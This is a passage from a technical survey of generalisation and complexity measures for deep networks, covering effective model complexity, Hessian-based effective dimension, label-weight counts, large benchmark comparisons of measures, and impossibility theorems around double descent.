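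Nakkiran and colleagues propose a different count, the effective model complexity, which depends on the whole training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs. For a small tolerance ε, it is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit with an average training error of at most ε. Noisy labels are harder to fit, so they lower this number, and longer training raises it. They conjecture that test error peaks where the effective model complexity is close to the actual number of training examples, and that well below or well above that point, any change that raises the complexity should lower the test error.

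"Deep Double Descent" points out that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't locate the peak in test error, because neither depends on the true labels or the training time, which both affect where the peak falls.

In the isotropic linear regression example with 200 features and noise variance 1, the training error of least squares on n > 200 examples is 1 − 200/n. With a tolerance of 0.1, the effective model complexity is therefore 222. The test error peaks at 200 examples, so the measure approximately predicts where the peak occurs.

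Applying the definition to a deep network takes a lot of computation, because we have to train the network on samples of many sizes to find out how many examples it can fit, and each run may take thousands of epochs. The tolerance is also a matter of judgement, and Nakkiran and colleagues used 0.1 as a rule of thumb. They also don't say how far from the peak counts as "sufficiently" far.

A more serious limitation is that the measure can be used to predict where the error peaks but not how large it is anywhere else. Even the conjectured direction can be wrong. In the isotropic example with 100 training examples and 200 features, reducing the ridge penalty from 10 to zero raises the effective model complexity from about 184 to 222, both well above 100. Under the conjecture the error should fall, but the excess risk rises from 2.75 to 3. This doesn't refute the conjecture for neural networks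 on natural data, but it shows that the conjecture can't hold for every method whose effective model complexity is well above the number of training examples.

### Counting the curved directions of the loss

Another proposal needs only one trained network. At the end of training, the loss rises steeply if we change the weights in some directions and hardly at all in others. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, count the steep directions. They take the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and compute

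effective dimension = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and z is a fixed positive constant. A direction with curvature far above z adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction with curvature far below z adds almost nothing. With eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01 and z = 1, the effective dimension is about 1.9. This is the effective dimension that Wilson later used to argue that large networks find solutions with short descriptions.

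A small experiment illustrates why flat directions might not count toward a network's complexity. Maddox and colleagues trained a network with 2,181 weights to classify points in the plane. When they moved the weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions, no point's predicted label changed. Moving them 0.1 along the three steepest directions substantially changed the decision boundary.

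They then trained ResNet18s of varying width on CIFAR-100. Among the networks with a training loss below 0.1, the correlation between effective dimension and test loss was 0.94. It was 0.93 for convolutional networks of varying width and depth. These are strong correlations for a measure that uses only the training data. However, only the test loss showed double descent in this experiment. Without label noise, the test error rate had no peak, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues had found one on CIFAR-100.

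The logarithm of the path norm, a much simpler quantity, did about as well. The path norm of a ReLU network is the square root of the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the squared product of the weights along the path. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss in the ResNets and 0.98 in the convolutional networks. Maddox and colleagues tried the logarithm only after the plain path norm had done badly, and they warn that its success depends on which models one compares.

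Linear regression is a harder test for the effective dimension. Curth and colleagues object that it does not fall past the interpolation threshold there, and they are right. For squared loss, the Hessian is XᵀX up to a constant factor, where X is the matrix of training inputs. Adding a feature never lowers the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix, so the effective dimension cannot fall when z is fixed. The values in the table come from large-sample formulas for the isotropic example with 100 training examples and z = 1.

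| Features | Effective dimension | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | Infinite |
| 200 | 99 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 3.71 |

The measure levels off near the number of examples, as the classical count of effective parameters did. Maddox and colleagues nevertheless plot a linear model in which their measure falls again along with the test error. They used 200 examples, 20 informative features and a growing number of noise features. By the argument above, their definition can't produce this fall unless z or the scale of the features changes with the size of the model.

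Networks may differ from linear regression partly because of their loss function. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, whose curvature with respect to a two-class output is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The curvature is 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. If wider networks end training with more confidence in the training labels, that alone shrinks their Hessian and lowers their effective dimension. This could happen even in a comparison restricted to networks with a training loss below 0.1.

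Like the output norm in Lee and Cherkassky's experiments, the Hessian changes when we rescale the weights of a ReLU network without changing its function. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parametrisation.

### Label weights for a trained network

Curth and colleagues defined an effective number of parameters using the weight of each training label in a prediction. In linear regression, this number decreased beyond the interpolation threshold. They left out neural networks because a network's prediction is not a weighted sum of its training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, showed how to write the prediction approximately as such a sum.

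1. A trained network's prediction is its prediction before training plus the changes from each training step.
2. If a step is small, the change in the prediction is close to the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, multiplied by the change in the weights.
3. With squared loss, the change in the weights is a sum over the examples in the batch, and each example contributes in proportion to its label minus the network's current prediction for it.
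4. If the current predictions are weighted sums of the labels, plus a term from the starting weights, they are still of that form after the step.

Suppose there is one training example with label y, and all predictions start at zero. In each step, the training prediction moves half of the remaining distance to y, and the prediction at a new input x moves by 0.3 times that distance. After one step, the prediction at x is 0.3y and the remaining distance is 0.5y. The second step adds 0.15y, so the prediction becomes 0.45y and the label has a weight of 0.45 at x. If the network's features had changed so that the second step moved the prediction by only 0.1 times the distance, the weight would be 0.35. The label weights therefore depend on every step of training. Jeffares and colleagues note that boosted trees have the same structure and differ only in how far each example moves the prediction.

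The approximation was tested on a three-layer network trained to tell apart the digits 3 and 5. With small learning rates, its error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of the usual linear approximation, which uses the gradients at the starting weights throughout training.

Jeffares and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error followed a double descent curve as the width grew. The effective number of parameters rose steadily with width at the training inputs, but at test inputs it fell past the interpolation threshold. Curth and colleagues had found the same pattern in trees, boosting and linear regression. In the MNIST experiment of *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, feature-similarity complexity was also lower for networks past the threshold. However, those networks started from random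 weights and the smaller ones from trained weights, and the starting weights strongly affect the measure.

Jeffares and colleagues also compared the two counts during grokking, where a network's test performance improves long after it has fitted its training data. They reproduced two published cases, a polynomial regression and a digit classifier with very large starting weights. In both, the gap between the count at training inputs and the count at test inputs widened during the late improvement in test error.

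The evidence comes from small networks, and the method will be hard to extend. It requires small learning rates and the gradient of the output for every training and test example at every step. It gives label weights in this form only for squared loss, whereas most classifiers use cross-entropy. The measure is also less closely tied to variance than in regression, because the labels influence the gradients of all later steps. It still leaves out bias, which is why it ranked ten parameters per example above two in the isotropic example.

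### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

All of these results compare a few families of networks in which usually only the size changes. A measure can then seem to explain the test error just because both depend on width. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to avoid this by varying seven settings at once (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), with three values for each. This gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and with repeated runs and a second dataset of house numbers they trained more than 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same small loss, and the networks they analysed had a training accuracy above 99%.

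They then computed about 40 measures for each network and tested whether a higher value went with a larger gap between training and test error. They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs ranked in the same order by the measure and by the gap, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A score of 1 means the orders always agree, 0 is what we would expect from guessing, and −1 means the order is always reversed.

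| Measure | Score over all pairs | Score when only width differs |
|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.24 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.36 |

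The scores for parameter count and VC dimension have the wrong sign, as the second descent would suggest for networks that all fit their data. The spectral-norm bound, of the kind that Nagarajan and Kolter saw grow with the training set, did worst. The best measure in the table is a form of sharpness, which measures how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error exceeds 10%. Its score of 0.48 means that it orders about three in four pairs of networks correctly.

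The last row is a useful benchmark because it is the true gap with a little noise added. Even that row scores only 0.36 when just the width differs, since networks of different widths had similar gaps, so sharpness does respectably at 0.27. But all the networks in the study fit their data comfortably, so the results can't show whether a measure rises and falls again around the peak in test error.

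Jiang and colleagues average their scores over many comparisons, and an average can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) looks at the worst case instead. It compares pairs of settings that differ in only one respect, such as depth 3 against depth 4, with ten networks trained for each setting. For each of 24 measures, it reports how often the measure predicted the wrong direction of change, using 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers.

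Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which its prediction was wrong every time. This is a severe standard, because a single bad pair is enough to fail a measure, and the results for individual settings are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, although some norm-based ones grew with the data for small networks. Norm-based measures were best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. All the measures had trouble predicting the effect of depth. One PAC-Bayes measure correctly predicted the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five.

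Changes in width matter most for double descent, but only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained after Dziugaite and colleagues discarded those in which the difference in test error was too small to distinguish from noise. Their networks were already far larger than necessary, so widening them barely changed the error. Even if a measure had predicted the effect of width well, that would tell us little about the second descent unless the sample included networks near the threshold.

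Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict test error accurately without causing it. The norm of an SVM's weights can give a good bound on its test error, but doubling the weights after training makes the bound worse without changing any prediction. The norm results from the data and the training rule, so we can trust it only while both stay fixed.

### Small changes in training

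Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined this weakness by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They changed only the optimiser or its learning rate, and these changes had little effect on the test error.

The path norm varied greatly with the optimiser and learning rate. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, it started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started at 100,000 or more and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as data were added. The path norm also continued to change after the networks had fitted all their training data, rising with Adam and falling with stochastic gradient descent.

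Zhang and Louis prove that a measure based on the size of the weights can change without any change in the predictions. Some networks compute the same function when we multiply their weights by a constant, because a normalisation step removes the scale. Training such a network with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as training it with a learning rate that grows exponentially and a weight decay that varies over time. The size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude between the two runs, so any measure that depends on it will differ too.

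A widely used PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but its values were nearly the same on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10. The random-label experiments had already shown that a measure must depend on the data, and this one depends on it too weakly.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a measure that does not depend on the trained weights. The measure, a PAC-Bayes bound, uses the probability that randomly chosen weights give a function that fits the training labels, the same quantity that fell with noisier labels in Wilson's Gaussian process example. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly, rose smoothly with label noise and followed the improvement from additional data. But it is the same for every optimiser and almost every training setting, so it can't describe a second descent that occurs during training. Because they compute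 it with a Gaussian process, it also leaves out any benefit from learning features.

### Limits on any measure

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no estimate of test error based only on the training set and the learned function can be close to the truth for all training algorithms and all data distributions. Any new formula of this kind will therefore also fail in some cases.

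Suppose 2n inputs are equally likely, the hypothesis class can label them in every possible way, and an algorithm returns a function that fits n training examples. At least half of the inputs are not in the training set. In one case, the learned function is the true rule, so its test error is zero. In another, coin tosses decided the labels of the unseen inputs, so the function gets half of them wrong on average, and its expected test error is at least 1/4. The training set and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any estimate of test error computed from them is also the same, and it must be off by at least 1/8 in one of the cases.

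The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues has the same constant. If the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, every estimate is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

An estimate may also use knowledge of the algorithm, for instance that it tends to find small weights. Gastpar and colleagues show limits to how much this helps. Their example uses parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. If an algorithm learns a suitable set of these functions well, no estimate of its test error can be within 1/4 of the truth for every distribution. For a similar problem with 11 labels instead of two, the 1/4 becomes 0.45.

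These theorems leave open whether some measure works for networks trained on photographs or text. Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for bounds for particular combinations of algorithm and distribution, and they acknowledge that others interpret their results differently. The theorems explain why a norm or a margin can't be enough without an assumption about the data, as Bartlett and Long also found for linear regression. The theorems concern how close an estimate is to the true error, and a measure that estimates the error poorly could still rank a set of image classifiers correctly.

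### Does the second descent matter in practice?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), Jeffares and van der Schaar question how much effort double descent deserves. They call it an edge case, a surprising effect that rarely appears in real applications. Like Belkin and colleagues, they attribute its rarity to regularisation and early stopping. They add that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't find it.

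OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work of Nakkiran and colleagues, says that the effect appears "when not using early stopping or regularization", but the full results include exceptions. ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise still had a peak in test error when each network was stopped at its best epoch. Convolutional networks trained with weight decay on noisy CIFAR-10 also showed double descent, both as width increased and as training continued. A fixed amount of weight decay therefore may not remove the peak, although the tuned penalties in the discussion of SRM nearly removed it.

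The absence of double descent in language models is weak evidence about the second descent. Models with many training tokens per weight, like those covered by Finzi and colleagues' bounds, are well below the interpolation threshold, so making them somewhat larger can't show what happens beyond it. The scaling studies support the narrower claim that people who train such models have little reason to worry about the peak.

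Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explanations that cover only double descent, but they do not suggest dropping the subject. They value extreme settings as tests of general theories, and they list the effective number of parameters for networks among the useful products of this research. The random-label experiments are a good precedent. Networks that have memorised random labels have no practical use, but the experiments ruled out VC dimension as an explanation of how useful networks generalise. Models that interpolate can rule out other measures in the same way. For example, parameter count gives a useful guarantee for a language model with many tokens per weight, and only models past the interpolation threshold show that a larger count can go with a lower error.

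Theorists have also begun to look for something other than a measure of complexity. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory they call learning mechanics is taking shape. It would describe how training proceeds and make falsifiable predictions about average quantities, such as a network's performance. They cite five bodies of work as evidence, including solvable models, limits in which networks become simple, and regularities that recur across many systems. Bounds on test error are not among the five, although the paper discusses how learning mechanics relates to statistical and information-theoretic approaches.

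Karkada and colleagues' prediction of learning curves from the covariance of images is an example of what the new paper, which Karkada co-wrote, calls for. It gives a number that can turn out to be wrong, which most of the measures in the large comparisons never did. However, it works for kernels, and nobody has an equally exact account of deep networks that learn their features. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* addresses such networks with a bound that splits the test loss into several possible causes of the peak, but it doesn't give a precise formula for the loss.
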